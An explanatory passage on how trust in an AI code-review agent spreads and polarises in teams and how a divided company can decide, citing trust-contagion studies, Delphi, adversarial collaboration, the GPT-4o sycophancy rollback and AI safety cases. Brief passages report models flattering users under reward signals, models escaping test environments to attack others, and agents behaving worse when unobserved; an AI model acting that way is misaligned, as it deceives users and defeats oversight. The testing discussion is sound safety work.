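When the colleague reports higher trust, the total for good experience rises in the same way. Suppose the hearsay weight is 10 and the engineer's totals are 19 and 3. Hearing her sceptical colleague's rating of 0.48 lowers her own from 0.86 to 0.73 if she trusts the colleague completely, but only to 0.85 if her trust in the colleague is 0.1. A newcomer with no experience of the agent is much easier to sway. Her totals are both 1, so a rating of 0.1 from a colleague she fully trusts lowers her rating from 0.50 to 0.17.

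Guo and colleagues prove that trust in their model settles down after repeated experience. This does not mean that two people settle at the same value. The pull of a colleague's opinion is proportional to the gap, so it weakens as they approach each other, while their different weights keep pushing them apart. Suppose that the two engineers go on reading comments and exchanging ratings indefinitely, with a hearsay weight of 10 and an agent that is right 90% of the time. Solving the equations gives these results:

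| Trust in each other | Engineer with equal weights settles near | Engineer who weights failures by ten settles near |
|---|---|---|
| No conversation at all | 0.90 | 0.47 |
| 0.1 | 0.74 | 0.53 |
| 1 (complete) | 0.62 | 0.57 |

Conversation removes most of the disagreement between people who trust each other and about half of it between people who don't. Neither outcome is necessarily more accurate. The agent is right 90% of the time, but the engineer who first rated it accurately has been talked out of that rating.

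The experiment behind the model used 15 pairs of people. Each person worked with one of two simulated drones, one right 90% of the time and the other 60%, and told their partner how much they trusted it. Over 15 sessions, a model that included hearsay fitted the ratings better than one based on direct experience alone. Including hearsay reduced the error from 0.085 to 0.057 for the better drone and from 0.107 to 0.082 for the worse one. The partners shared a bonus, and the model assumes that they reported their trust honestly, but a product manager with a deadline at the payments company might claim more confidence in the agent than he has.

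Other research suggests that a teammate's opinion of an AI has more influence on colleagues who trust that teammate. *You, Me, and the AI* (2025) combines an online experiment, in which people with work experience judged how trustworthy an AI teammate was, with an observational study of people's behaviour towards an AI with a physical body. In both, a human teammate's trust in the AI strongly predicted the participant's own. The relationship disappeared when participants considered the teammate less trustworthy. The observational study cannot establish how much of the agreement came from influence, since two people who watch the same machine will often reach the same opinion anyway. The online experiment is better evidence of influence, but it measured opinions, not behaviour.

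In *Understanding the processes of trust and distrust contagion in Human–AI Teams*, Duan, Zhou and colleagues (2025) interviewed 36 people who had worked in three-member teams that included an AI. A teammate whom the participants found trustworthy could speed up the spread of either trust or distrust. Such interviews can show why people listened to a colleague, but not how often this happens or how long the effect lasts.

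Opinions about an AI system can also spread between teams. Duan and others ran a laboratory experiment with 40 people in which two teams, each with two people and an AI, carried out simulated reconnaissance with a remotely piloted aircraft. Distrust of the AI spread more easily than trust, both within a team and from one team to the other. Within a team, people formed their view of the AI mainly by working with it, while word of mouth had more influence between teams and spread distrust in particular. Distrust reached the other team even though participants favoured their own team when judging whom to trust.

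If the same happens at work, an engineer in another office could become a sceptic without ever using the agent. She would have no good experience of her own to weigh against what she heard, and little reason to try it.

Experimenters can separate influence from coincidence by controlling what a colleague says. *Less Trust, More Mirroring Words* (2025) describes a resource allocation game in which 42 participants played alongside an AI and a teammate who was secretly working for the researchers and had practised expressing high, neutral or low trust in the AI. The researchers looked for contagion by measuring how closely the players' wording came to match, and linked closer matching to lower trust. Wording is an indirect measure, because someone can pick up a colleague's phrases without adopting their opinion.

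The AI can influence a team that distrusts it. In the experiments in *Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams* (2024), teams trusted an unhelpful AI assistant significantly less than a helpful one, but the unhelpful assistant still drew their attention to the parts of the task it mentioned and affected the words they used. A sceptic at the payments company who reads the agent's comments before reviewing a change is therefore not giving an independent opinion, even if she disagrees with every comment. The paper also raises the possibility that people unite against an AI they regard as an outsider, which would be a poor reason for a team to agree.

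### When the gap stops closing

Conversation usually narrows differences of opinion, and one possible reason a team stays split is chance. In *Modeling Automation Trust Diffusion in Teams* (2026), Renata and Lee simulated team members who use an automated system, take turns and talk to one another, with events occurring partly at random. The members' trust did not converge on similar values over time. Renata and Lee call this behaviour contingent, meaning that small disturbances lead to different endpoints.

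Suppose two new engineers start on the same day with the same attitude to the agent. One sees a false alarm on Monday and has lunch with a sceptic, while the other sees the same false alarm on Friday after a good week. If trust within the company depends on chance events like these, the two could still be far apart a year later, and their manager would be wrong to put it down to personality. Renata and Lee point out that the usual assumption that trust converges comes from studies lasting only hours or days. They report that their results are consistent with data from human subjects, but the long-run divergence comes from a simulation, which they developed with missions such as deep space exploration in mind.

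People also choose whom they talk to. O'Connor and Weatherall (2017), in *Scientific Polarization*, note that psychologists call it group polarisation when like-minded people discuss something and end up with stronger beliefs than any of them had at the start. The two usual explanations are that people hear new arguments for the side they already favour, and that they want to appear at least as committed as those around them.

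The Beta model can illustrate how new arguments have this effect. Three engineers have each read a different set of 20 comments, of which 18 were good and two were false alarms, so each has trust of 0.86. Over lunch, they accurately describe the false alarms to one another but leave out the good comments, which are less interesting to talk about. Each engineer now knows of six false alarms but only 18 good comments, so her trust falls to 19/26, or 0.73. If they had also shared the good comments, each would have counted 54 good comments and six false alarms, and her trust would have risen to 0.89.

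This kind of polarisation depends on people hearing only part of the evidence. O'Connor and Weatherall asked whether a group could split even when everyone hears all of it. Their example was the dispute over chronic Lyme disease. Most doctors believe that a short course of antibiotics cures Lyme, a tick-borne infection, and that lingering symptoms have other causes. A minority treat patients with antibiotics for long periods. Both sides want patients to recover and can read the same studies, but they distrust each other's data. The majority suspect quackery, while the minority suspect industry influence.

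In the model, people choose between a familiar option that succeeds half the time and a new one that is somewhat better, but they don't know whether the new one is somewhat better or somewhat worse. Each person's belief that the new option is better is a number from 0 to 1. Anyone whose belief is above 0.5 tries the new option several times and tells everybody the results. The others stay with the familiar option, which produces no evidence about the new one.

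If people took all the evidence at face value, they would update by Bayes' rule and eventually agree, usually on the truth. In the model, people instead give less credence to results from someone whose belief differs from their own. Let d be the difference between the two beliefs, and m a number that sets how quickly confidence in the other person's evidence falls as d grows. As long as m × d is below 1, O'Connor and Weatherall's equations simplify to

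new belief = (1 − m × d) × (belief after a full Bayesian update) + m × d × (old belief).

When m × d reaches 1, the person ignores the evidence altogether.

Engineers at the payments company might disagree about whether the agent is a better reviewer than a human colleague. Suppose the agent's review is more useful than the colleague's on either 60% or 40% of changes. Anna assigns a probability of 0.6 to the 60% figure, Beth assigns it 0.3, and m is 2. Anna uses the agent on ten changes and finds its review more useful on seven. This result is (0.6/0.4)^7 × (0.4/0.6)^3 = 1.5^4, or about 5.06, times as likely if the true figure is 60% as it is if the figure is 40%.

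Anna trusts her own evidence completely. Her odds were 0.6 to 0.4, or 1.5. Multiplying by 5.06 gives 7.6, which is a belief of 0.88.

Beth's odds were 0.3 to 0.7, or 0.43. A full update would take them to 2.17, which is a belief of 0.68. But she and Anna differ by 0.3, so m × d is 0.6, and her new belief is

0.4 × 0.68 + 0.6 × 0.3 ≈ 0.45.

Both have moved towards the truth on the same evidence, but the gap between them has grown from 0.30 to 0.43. Beth will give Anna's next results a weight of only 14%.

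O'Connor and Weatherall give these four beliefs as an example. The danger is clearer with a third engineer, Carol, who starts at 0.2. A full update would take her to 0.56, but she gives Anna's results a weight of only 20% and ends at 0.27. She is now 0.61 away from Anna. Since m is 2, she ignores anyone more than 0.5 away, so nothing Anna reports later will affect her. She won't find out for herself either, because she believes the agent is worse and does not use it.

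If Anna gets another seven out of ten, Beth's belief rises just above 0.50 and she starts using the agent. Beth then counts her own results in full, and Carol counts them at a weight of about 54%, because their beliefs are still fairly close. A colleague in the middle can therefore provide evidence to someone who has stopped listening to the enthusiasts. But if Beth had begun slightly lower, her belief might not have risen above 0.50 either.

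O'Connor and Weatherall ran the simulation 1,000 times for each combination of settings, with groups of two to 20 people. Without discounting, every run ended in agreement. With discounting, 40% of runs across all settings ended in agreement on the truth, 10% in agreement on the wrong answer and 50% in a permanent split. A run counted as a split even if only one person permanently dissented. O'Connor and Weatherall warn against taking these percentages too seriously, since they depend on the choice of settings. Faster discounting produced more splits and left more people with the false belief.

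The split is only permanent if people eventually disregard the other side completely. With m at 1, the two sides always have some influence on each other, and the group eventually agrees. But this typically takes two or three times as long as it would without discounting, and a company may have to decide about its agent before then. O'Connor and Weatherall also tried a version in which people who strongly distrusted the other side became less confident in whatever its evidence supported. The camps then grew increasingly certain of opposite conclusions.

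People sometimes have good reason to discount evidence because of its source. If the product manager's bonus depends on the agent's success, the security analyst would be foolish to treat his figures like anybody else's. O'Connor and Weatherall agree, and cite the tobacco industry's misleading research as a case where discounting was necessary. But everyone in their model is honest and equally competent, so discounting can only do harm there. They criticise using disagreement itself as the sign that someone is unreliable, and suggest that people could instead be wary of sources whose results persistently differ from most others. At the payments company, the analyst would compare the product manager's figures with those of several other teams before deciding that he is biased.

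A group can also stay divided because its members want to fit in. *Conformity in Scientific Networks* (2018), by the same pair, models people who prefer to act like those around them, and finds that this preference can produce lasting disagreement. An engineer in a sceptical team might privately think well of the agent but keep reviewing everything by hand because her teammates do. Her colleagues would see one more person who avoids the agent, and nobody would learn anything from her use of it. O'Connor and Weatherall call this a "how-possibly" result, meaning that it shows conformity could split a group without showing that it has split any particular one.

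### Whether camps do harm

Researchers use the term "trust dispersion" for the spread of trust levels among members of one team. Two teams can have the same average trust but different dispersion. For example, one team has four members who all have trust of 0.6, and another has two members at 0.9 and two at 0.3. Both teams average 0.6, but the standard deviation, a common measure of spread, is 0 for the first team and 0.3 for the second.

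A wide spread in trust levels does not prove that a team has split into camps. A team whose members have trust levels of 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 has an average of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.22, but no obvious line divides it. To find camps, somebody has to ask team members whose evidence they are willing to use, because a survey of trust levels does not measure that.

In *Trust Dispersion and Effective Human-AI Collaboration*, Nols, Ulfert-Blank and Parush describe how dispersion could damage a team. Members who value the AI's recommendations differently will find it harder to reach a joint decision. They may also have less confidence in one another and spend more time monitoring each other's work. At the payments company, a sceptic might quietly review again every change that an enthusiast had accepted on the agent's advice. Nols and colleagues cite research on human teams in which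 large differences in how much members trusted one another were associated with worse performance. Trust in a machine may not work the same way as trust between colleagues, and the researchers offer their claims about AI as propositions for others to test.

They also argue that differences in trust can help, because people with different opinions often know different things. The release engineer in the earlier example knows about 20 false alarms, and the security analyst knows about 180 problems that the agent caught. If the company averaged their ratings, it would get 0.73, which is too low for an agent that is right 90% of the time. Asking each of them what she had seen would give the company the right answer. Differences in trust may also show that the agent is good at some tasks and poor at others, and that each colleague has mostly seen its work on one kind.

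According to Nols and colleagues, whether a team gets the benefit or the conflict depends on psychological safety. This is the members' shared sense that they can take interpersonal risks, such as admitting a doubt or asking a basic question, without the team embarrassing, rejecting or punishing them. They cite a study of human teams in which conflict, usually associated with worse performance, could improve performance when psychological safety was high. They propose that the same applies to disagreement about an AI. An engineer who fears looking obstructive will keep her 20 false alarms to herself, and the rest of the team will go on thinking there were two.

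This argument works for information that people withhold, but less well for evidence they have heard and chosen not to believe. In O'Connor and Weatherall's model, everyone speaks freely and hears every result, yet half the runs ended in a split. A team with excellent psychological safety could therefore still divide, and its members would know exactly why they disagreed. Procedures for group decisions have to deal with evidence that people distrust as well as information that they withhold.

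Team size may matter too. In *Would you trust an AI team member?*, Georganta and Ulfert (2024) compared teams that believed they included an AI with teams that knew all their members were human, using 247 teams of two and 106 teams of three. In teams of two, people trusted the supposed AI less than a human teammate because they saw it as less trustworthy, not because they saw it as less like themselves. PsyPost's *Trust in human vs AI teammates depends on team size, study finds* reports a different result for teams of three. One plausible reason is that two people working with an AI can influence each other, whereas a person paired with an AI has no human teammate to discuss it with.

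These results may not carry over fully to a workplace, because the "AI" was a person the researchers had trained to communicate like an AI, and the teams met only for a short structured task. An engineer who works with the payments company's agent every day for a year will learn things about it that nobody could learn in three sessions with an actor. Teams of three are also too small to show much about camps, since the two humans can only split one against one.

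Removing disagreement also has drawbacks. A team whose members all trust the agent at 0.9 agrees completely, but it is badly miscalibrated if the agent is right 60% of the time. In O'Connor and Weatherall's simulations, some groups agreed on the wrong option and stopped testing the better one, so they had no way to discover their mistake. The researchers note that a group can benefit from temporary disagreement because someone keeps testing each option.

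The payments company benefits from its sceptics because it can compare the agent's results with those of engineers who still review changes by hand. If the enthusiasts persuaded everyone to rely on the agent, the company would soon have no human reviews for comparison.

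## How a divided group can reach a sound decision

Suppose four engineers at the payments company have each seen the agent miss one rounding error in a different part of the software, and each took it for a fluke. Together, the four errors would reveal a weakness that matters a great deal to a company that handles money. All four engineers have also read the vendor's monthly summary, which is favourable. If the company calls a meeting and lets everyone talk until they agree, the group will probably spend its time on the summary rather than the errors.

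### What open discussion leaves out

Say that each engineer has a 30% chance of mentioning any particular fact she knows. If n people know a fact and speak up independently, the probability that at least one of them mentions it is

1 − (1 − 0.3)^n.

The summary, which all four people have read, has a 76% chance of coming up. Each rounding error has a 30% chance. The chance that at least two errors come up, so that somebody might notice a pattern, is 35%, and the chance that all four errors come up is below 1%.

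Psychologists call this situation a hidden profile. Each person's facts point to one option, but the group's combined facts point to another. Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, studied this by asking groups of four students to choose between three fictional candidates for student president. Candidate A had eight good qualities, and the other two had four each. When every student saw all the information, 83% of groups chose A. In another version, each student saw all of A's bad qualities but only two of the good ones, although the group together still had the full set. Only 25% of these students preferred A before the discussion, and talking did little to change the outcome, with 24% of groups choosing A.

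*Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making* (Lu, Yuan and McLeod, 2012) combined 65 such studies, covering 3,189 groups. Groups facing a hidden profile were eight times less likely to find the best option than groups whose members all had full information. They also mentioned far more of the facts everyone knew than of those only one person knew, a gap of two standard deviations. Groups that brought out more of their unshared facts made better decisions. Meeting by computer instead of in person made no difference, so moving the argument to a chat channel would not help the payments company.

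The experiments mostly used short tasks with right answers that the experimenters had set beforehand. Engineers can look things up and return to a subject the next week, which should help. But they also have far more facts that they could forget, and they sometimes have a reason to keep quiet.

Sharing all the facts does not guarantee a sound decision. In *Preference-Consistent Evaluation of Information in the Hidden Profile Paradigm*, Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt (2003) gave individuals the complete information after they had formed a preference from part of it. Many kept their first choice because they judged the facts supporting it more important. A good procedure therefore has to collect what people know before they commit themselves publicly, and give them a reason to revise their views.

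### Private estimates, then revision

The Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, replaces meetings with questionnaires that experts answer privately. A coordinator sends everyone an anonymous summary of the answers and reasons, and the experts answer again. After a few rounds, the coordinator takes the median or average of the final answers.

Private answers are valuable because independent errors partly cancel. If n unbiased estimates each have a typical error of s, and their errors have a correlation of r, the typical error of their average is

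s × √(r + (1 − r)/n).

If five people make estimates with unrelated errors, the typical error of their average is 0.45 times one person's typical error. If they talk first and the correlation between their errors rises to 0.6, the figure is 0.82, and the group is only slightly more accurate than one person.

In their 2001 review, *Expert Opinions in Forecasting*, Rowe and Wright counted the studies that had compared Delphi with alternatives. Delphi groups were more accurate than ordinary discussion groups in five studies, less accurate in one, and tied in two. They were more accurate than a simple average of first answers in twelve studies, less accurate in two, and tied in two. The advantage is consistent, but the counts give little indication of its size.

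Delphi can also produce unreliable agreement. In an early RAND exercise, Dalkey and Helmer asked seven experts how many atomic bombs an enemy would need to cut American arms production by a given amount. The first answers ran from 50 to 5,000 and the last from 167 to 360. Nobody knows whether the true number lay in the narrower range. People who see that their answers are far from the median may move towards it because they have learned something or because they dislike standing out.

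The IDEA protocol, which ecologists and risk researchers developed from Delphi, allows more discussion than Delphi does. Its name stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. Each person first gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best estimate, and their confidence that the truth lies between the two extremes. The group then sees everyone's figures without names and discusses them with a facilitator, to share evidence and find out whether people have understood the question in the same way. Nobody has to agree. Each person then makes a second private estimate, and the facilitator averages the second estimates.

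*Eliciting Improved Quantitative Judgements Using the IDEA Protocol* (Hemming and colleagues, 2018) tested the protocol on 14 future events on the Great Barrier Reef, with 76 participants in eight groups. The researchers scored the answers after the events had happened. The group averages were almost always more accurate than individual answers, and discussion improved both.

Either method needs a question that will eventually have an answer, such as "How many faulty changes in 1,000 would the agent pass?" rather than "Is the agent safe?" Neither helps much when everyone in the group lacks the same information. In a team of five, answers may not stay anonymous, because everybody knows who writes about card data. The company can at least make sure that the most senior person does not answer first.

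### Assigned and genuine dissent

A common remedy for premature agreement is to appoint a devil's advocate, who argues against the favoured plan whether or not she believes her own objections. *Effects of Devil's Advocacy and Dialectical Inquiry on Decision Making* (Schwenk, 1990) pooled laboratory experiments and found that people who heard a devil's advocate made better decisions than people who received only an expert's recommendation. It found no reliable benefit from dialectical inquiry, in which someone presents a complete rival plan built on opposite assumptions.

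A dissenter who really holds the minority view seems to help a group more than someone playing devil's advocate. *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared the two and found that genuine dissenters prompted more and better solutions than any version of the devil's advocate role. In related work, Nemeth and other colleagues found that a devil's advocate led listeners to think of further arguments for what they already believed. People can listen to a colleague who is only playing a role and feel that they have considered the other side.

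Genuine disagreement also helps with hidden profiles, which are decisions where no one member has enough information to find the best option. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2006) gave 135 three-person groups a hiring decision of this kind. Groups whose members all initially preferred the same wrong candidate hardly ever found the best one. Groups whose members disagreed found the best candidate more often, even when all of them were wrong at the start, mainly because they discussed the candidates more intensively.

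A divided company does not need to appoint a critic of the agent when the security analyst already is one. It could ask her to write down her case and require the agent's supporters to answer it. An assigned critic is more useful when everyone agrees or when the real critics are too junior to be heard.

*The Social Blindspot in Human–AI Collaboration* (Yan, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives managers a reason to hesitate before assigning an AI to raise objections, even though an AI does not get tired of objecting or worry about its career. In the experiment, 905 people worked in online groups of three, in which none, one or two of the members were AI agents. Nobody told the participants about the agents. The groups spent ten minutes discussing a survival problem, an ethical dilemma or a piece of creative writing. Some agents had instructions to challenge and question, others to encourage and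 build consensus.

The contrarian agents lowered psychological safety and outside raters' assessments of discussion quality. The supportive agents improved the discussion and left psychological safety unchanged. Participants were poor at telling which teammates were AI, and the effects remained after the researchers controlled for differences in that ability.

A company that openly labelled its AI critic might get a different result, and any contrarian would struggle in ten minutes among strangers. The agents also disagreed as a matter of style rather than objecting to something in particular, as a useful critic would. Still, a group most needs to hear from the people with awkward facts, and an AI that makes them less willing to speak could do more harm than good. If the company wants objections from a model, each person could read them privately after writing down her own.

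### A test that both camps accept

When people disregard whatever the other camp reports, the two sides can use an adversarial collaboration, in which they design the test together and agree before seeing any data what each result would mean. This makes it much harder to dismiss the result because of who collected the data.

The term "adversarial collaboration" is associated with the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. In one example, the motivation researchers Gary Latham and Miriam Erez had obtained opposite results on whether people are more committed to goals that they help to set. With Edwin Locke as mediator, they designed a series of joint experiments, published in 1988. Much of the conflict came from differences in their instructions. Erez had told people their goals curtly, while Latham had explained the goals and encouraged people to reach them. Neither had thought this detail important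 enough to settle the dispute, and they found it because each had to watch how the other worked.

The method can also fail. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg et al., 2024) describes a Forecasting Research Institute project that brought together 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The worried group put the probability at 20% and the sceptics at 0.12%. They looked for cruxes, questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best they found would, on average, close the gap by only about one percentage point. Neither group moved much towards the other during the project, and their disagreement depended mostly on questions that no test could settle within a few years.

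The payments company can check for this before spending any money. The product manager put the chance of a hidden problem at 5%, and a colleague put it at 50%. If the agent passed a test with a 30% chance of exposing such a problem, their estimates would still differ by almost 38 percentage points. If the test had a 90% chance of exposing it, the gap would shrink to about 9 points. If they test the agent at all, they should therefore use the stronger test.

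Each person also needs to write down what she will do after each possible test result. An answer such as "I'd find that interesting" is not enough, because it doesn't commit her to an action. If the analyst would refuse and the product manager would go ahead whatever the result, someone with authority needs to decide between them, because a test would not change either position.

### Who has to prove what

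Often the available evidence doesn't settle the disagreement, and the outcome depends on which side has the burden of proof. Either the system stays in use until someone shows that it is unsafe, or it stays out of use until someone shows that it is safe.

If the threshold is the analyst's 0.5% and both sides must meet the usual 95% standard, the sceptics would need at least five failures in 300 reviews to show that the agent's failure rate was above the threshold. Its supporters could not show that the rate was below the threshold even if the agent had never failed, because 300 clean reviews put the upper limit on the rate at 1%. With four or fewer failures, neither side can meet the standard, so the default applies.

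Those who want the system should arguably carry the burden of proof, because they usually gain from it and because they or the vendor can get the evidence more easily than a critic can. Waiting is also easier to reverse than a leak of card data. But human reviewers make mistakes too, and a company that requires proof of the agent's reliability but not of theirs may keep the worse reviewer. A standard can also be so strict that it rules the system out without anyone having to defend that decision.

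A deadline can shift the burden of proof onto people who have doubts, even if nobody says so. *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a New York Times report published in The Straits Times, describes two OpenAI employees who told executives that the company was not doing enough to secure its models during testing. Executives answered that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. The employees' doubts would have had to outweigh a release date. Models later escaped their test environments and attacked other organisations.

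Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not deploy a model that reaches a "High" capability threshold until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. At the "Critical" threshold, it must also have safeguards in place during development, whether or not it plans a release. An internal group of leaders recommends safeguards, and OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the advice. The framework covers only certain categories of danger, and an update that OpenAI launched the same month had a fault outside those categories.

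### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

GPT-4o was then the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) recounts that the company had made five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness in a year. The new update combined several changes, partly to make better use of feedback, memory and recent data.

OpenAI trains such a model partly by having it write responses, scoring them with several reward signals, and making high-scoring responses more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change in the update had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Sycophancy, a tendency to please the user, here included not only flattery but also validating people's doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on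 impulse.

Before a launch, OpenAI ran automated tests of skills such as mathematics, coding and chat. It also ran safety tests, mostly for harm by malicious users, that could block a release. Experienced staff talked to the model in what the company informally called "vibe checks". Finally, in A/B tests, OpenAI gave the model to a small number of users and compared their ratings and behaviour with those of other users.

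The automated tests generally looked good, and the users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off. Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for a while, but the testers did not call the model sycophantic, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. No test in the launch process measured sycophancy.

By its own account, OpenAI then had to decide whether to withhold the update solely because of the testers' subjective impressions, despite the positive results, and it chose to launch. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday the company could see that the model was not behaving as it should, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives, to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.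 *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first and shorter statement, reports that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users.

The testers shared what they had noticed, so this was not a hidden profile in the strict sense, but the company gave their observations too little weight. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, thought the biggest mistake was letting the automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule the vibe checks. The newsletter Interconnects is more sympathetic, because odd models are common in AI development, it is hard to identify what is odd about them, and relying on an impression feels risky when there are perhaps hundreds of other signals.

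An example with invented numbers shows why both reactions are reasonable. Suppose that 5% of updates have a serious hidden behavioural fault, and that testers feel something is off in 80% of the faulty updates and 20% of the sound ones. A warning from testers then raises the probability of a fault from 5% to about 17%. About five out of six warnings would still be false alarms, so withholding every update that felt odd would hold back many sound ones.

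Good user ratings should not have reassured anyone about flattery. If a flattering update gets good ratings 90% of the time and a sound one 70%, good ratings raise the probability that the update is flattering from 17% to 21%. Rather than launch or abandon the update, OpenAI could have asked the testers what felt off, written a test for it and waited a week.

In the account it published on 2 May, OpenAI called the launch the wrong decision. It promised these changes:

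- Faults of behaviour such as deception, hallucination (making things up), unreliability or an unsuitable personality can now block a launch. This applies even when the only evidence is indirect or a matter of testers' judgement and the A/B results are good.
- Sycophancy tests become part of the launch process.
- Hands-on testing counts for more in the final decision, and some updates go first to users who volunteer to try them.
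- OpenAI announces even subtle updates, and explains their known limitations.

The promise about blocking launches changes the burden of proof most, because testers no longer have to disprove favourable data for their doubts to count. But it does not specify how strong a doubt must be, so a company under pressure to release could follow the rule and still judge each doubt too weak.

### Writing the argument down

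A safety case forces a company to state what it is claiming and who must support it. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries used them long before AI developers became interested in them. To build one, a company starts with a claim, divides it into smaller claims, and attaches evidence to each. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that developers of the most capable models use them to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy, including inside their own company.

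For the payments company's agent, the main claim might be that it can on its own approve changes to help pages and internal tools, with no more than five bad approvals in 1,000 changes. Supporting claims would cover its failure rate on such changes, its lack of access to card data, and its behaviour when no person is checking. If any of these claims lacks evidence, the agent does not get the permission. A sceptic can challenge a particular claim instead of the whole project, and her colleagues can see whether they have answered her.

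The document can also become a formality. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that the people preparing it had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown successfully for decades, and had treated the work as paperwork. A team that relies on its agent's clean record could easily do the same.

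In September 2026, after its agents had been involved in several security incidents, OpenAI proposed using safety cases during training, before the deployment stage. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for structured safety documentation before a company continues any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which rewards shape the behaviour of its most advanced models. Training would stop unless the team made the case for continuing. OpenAI describes full safety cases as an aspiration because each new level of capability adds complexity, making it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

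*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* describes OpenAI's procedure for reviewing the safety of a training run. The safety case must cover the training itself, the containment of the model and live monitoring. A colleague then looks for flaws in the argument, independently estimates the risk and presents both in a dissent report, to which the training team must respond. Senior leaders review the result, and each of them can veto the run. These leaders include the head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. The run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority safety alert within a set time. It also pauses if someone discovers a new problem that could invalidate the safety case.

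The Nimrod team had no equivalent of the dissent report, but the report makes someone an assigned devil's advocate, a role with the weakness that Nemeth and her colleagues found. OpenAI could reduce this weakness by choosing someone who already has doubts about the run. The training team's duty to respond in writing should also help, because the team cannot just listen politely.

Giving each reviewer a veto stops more flawed runs than a majority vote, but also more sound ones. Suppose each of three reviewers has a 50% chance of spotting a fatal flaw and a 10% chance of wrongly objecting to a sound run. If they judge independently, individual vetoes stop 87.5% of flawed runs and 27% of sound ones, while a majority vote stops 50% of flawed runs and 3% of sound ones. The veto is better when a bad run does far more harm than a delay. It adds much less protection if all three reviewers rely on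 the same document and overlook the same gap.

According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the September guidelines covered only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment. By 18 November, OpenAI was reporting in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to use by its own employees, and from there to the public.

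OpenAI's leaders have since suggested a similar burden of proof for the whole industry. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), they want companies to show that they have adequate safeguards each time their models are about to pass an agreed capability threshold. They would base the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. But OpenAI's chief scientist concedes that perplexity figures are hard to compare between laboratories. Outsiders also cannot verify OpenAI's figures, which it calculates with internal code, so the company cannot use them to meet a burden of proof.

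### The payments company decides

The proposal at the payments company is to let the agent approve on its own any changes to help pages and internal tools. Before any meeting, a facilitator asks the staff to list every fault they have seen the agent miss. Five people also estimate how many faulty changes of this kind it would pass in every 1,000. The product manager answers 2, the engineer who made the proposal 3, her colleague 5, the security analyst 10 and the release engineer 40.

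The team learns of the four rounding errors from the lists, and everyone agrees to exclude any tool that calculates amounts of money. The release engineer's 40 turns out to include false alarms, which delay a release but do not let a fault through. In the second private round the answers are 2, 2, 3, 3 and 5, with a median of 3. The team's widest apparent disagreement came largely from a misunderstanding of the question.

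The group still needs a threshold for bad approvals. The engineer could accept 20 in 1,000, and the analyst 5. The executive responsible for the decision chooses 5 and requires the agent's supporters to show that it meets that limit.

At 300 reviews every six months, new evidence would take years to accumulate, so the two camps agree to test the agent on past changes of the same kind. These changes date from before the company bought the agent, and their faults have had time to surface. The camps choose the changes and define a fault together. They first plan to use 1,500 changes. Showing a rate below 5 in 1,000 with 95% confidence would require the agent to approve no more than two faulty changes. An agent with a true rate of 3 in 1,000, which they believe theirs has, would have only a 17% chance of meeting that limit. With 3,000 changes, the limit would be eight and the chance would rise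 to 46%, so they choose the larger test.

For the product manager, who worries about how the agent behaves unobserved, they plant faults in copies of 100 recent changes and submit each copy twice. One version names a human reviewer and the other gives no sign that anyone will look. If the agent really catches 85% of the faults in both versions, it will miss ten or more extra faults in the unobserved version only about 3% of the time by luck. Everyone then signs this rule:

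| Result | Decision |
|---|---|
| At most 8 faulty changes passed, and fewer than ten extra misses when unobserved | The agent may approve these changes alone. |
| 9 to 22 faulty changes passed, and fewer than ten extra misses when unobserved | The agent continues to comment only. Nobody reopens the question for six months unless the vendor releases a new version. |
| 23 or more faulty changes passed, or ten or more extra misses when unobserved | The engineer withdraws the proposal, and the company reviews how much its staff rely on the agent's comments. |

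At 23, the sceptics would have shown, to the same 95% standard, that the agent's rate was above the threshold. Old changes are an imperfect guide to new ones, and the agent might notice that they are old, so the analyst asks for spot checks to continue if the agent passes.

Suppose the agent passes 11 faulty changes and misses two extra faults when unobserved. Its measured rate is 3.7 in 1,000, which is better than the analyst asked for, but the uncertainty range extends above 5, so the agent goes on commenting. The engineer thinks the company is wasting her colleagues' time, and she may be right, but she signed the rule before she knew which side it would favour.

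## Logs and traceability

The agent at the payments company still comments on code changes, and engineers still approve every change. A developer rewrites the code that calculates refunds, the agent comments that it has found no problems, and an engineer approves the change. Three weeks later, customers in Japan complain that their refunds are wrong, and the sceptics blame the agent while the enthusiasts blame the engineer.

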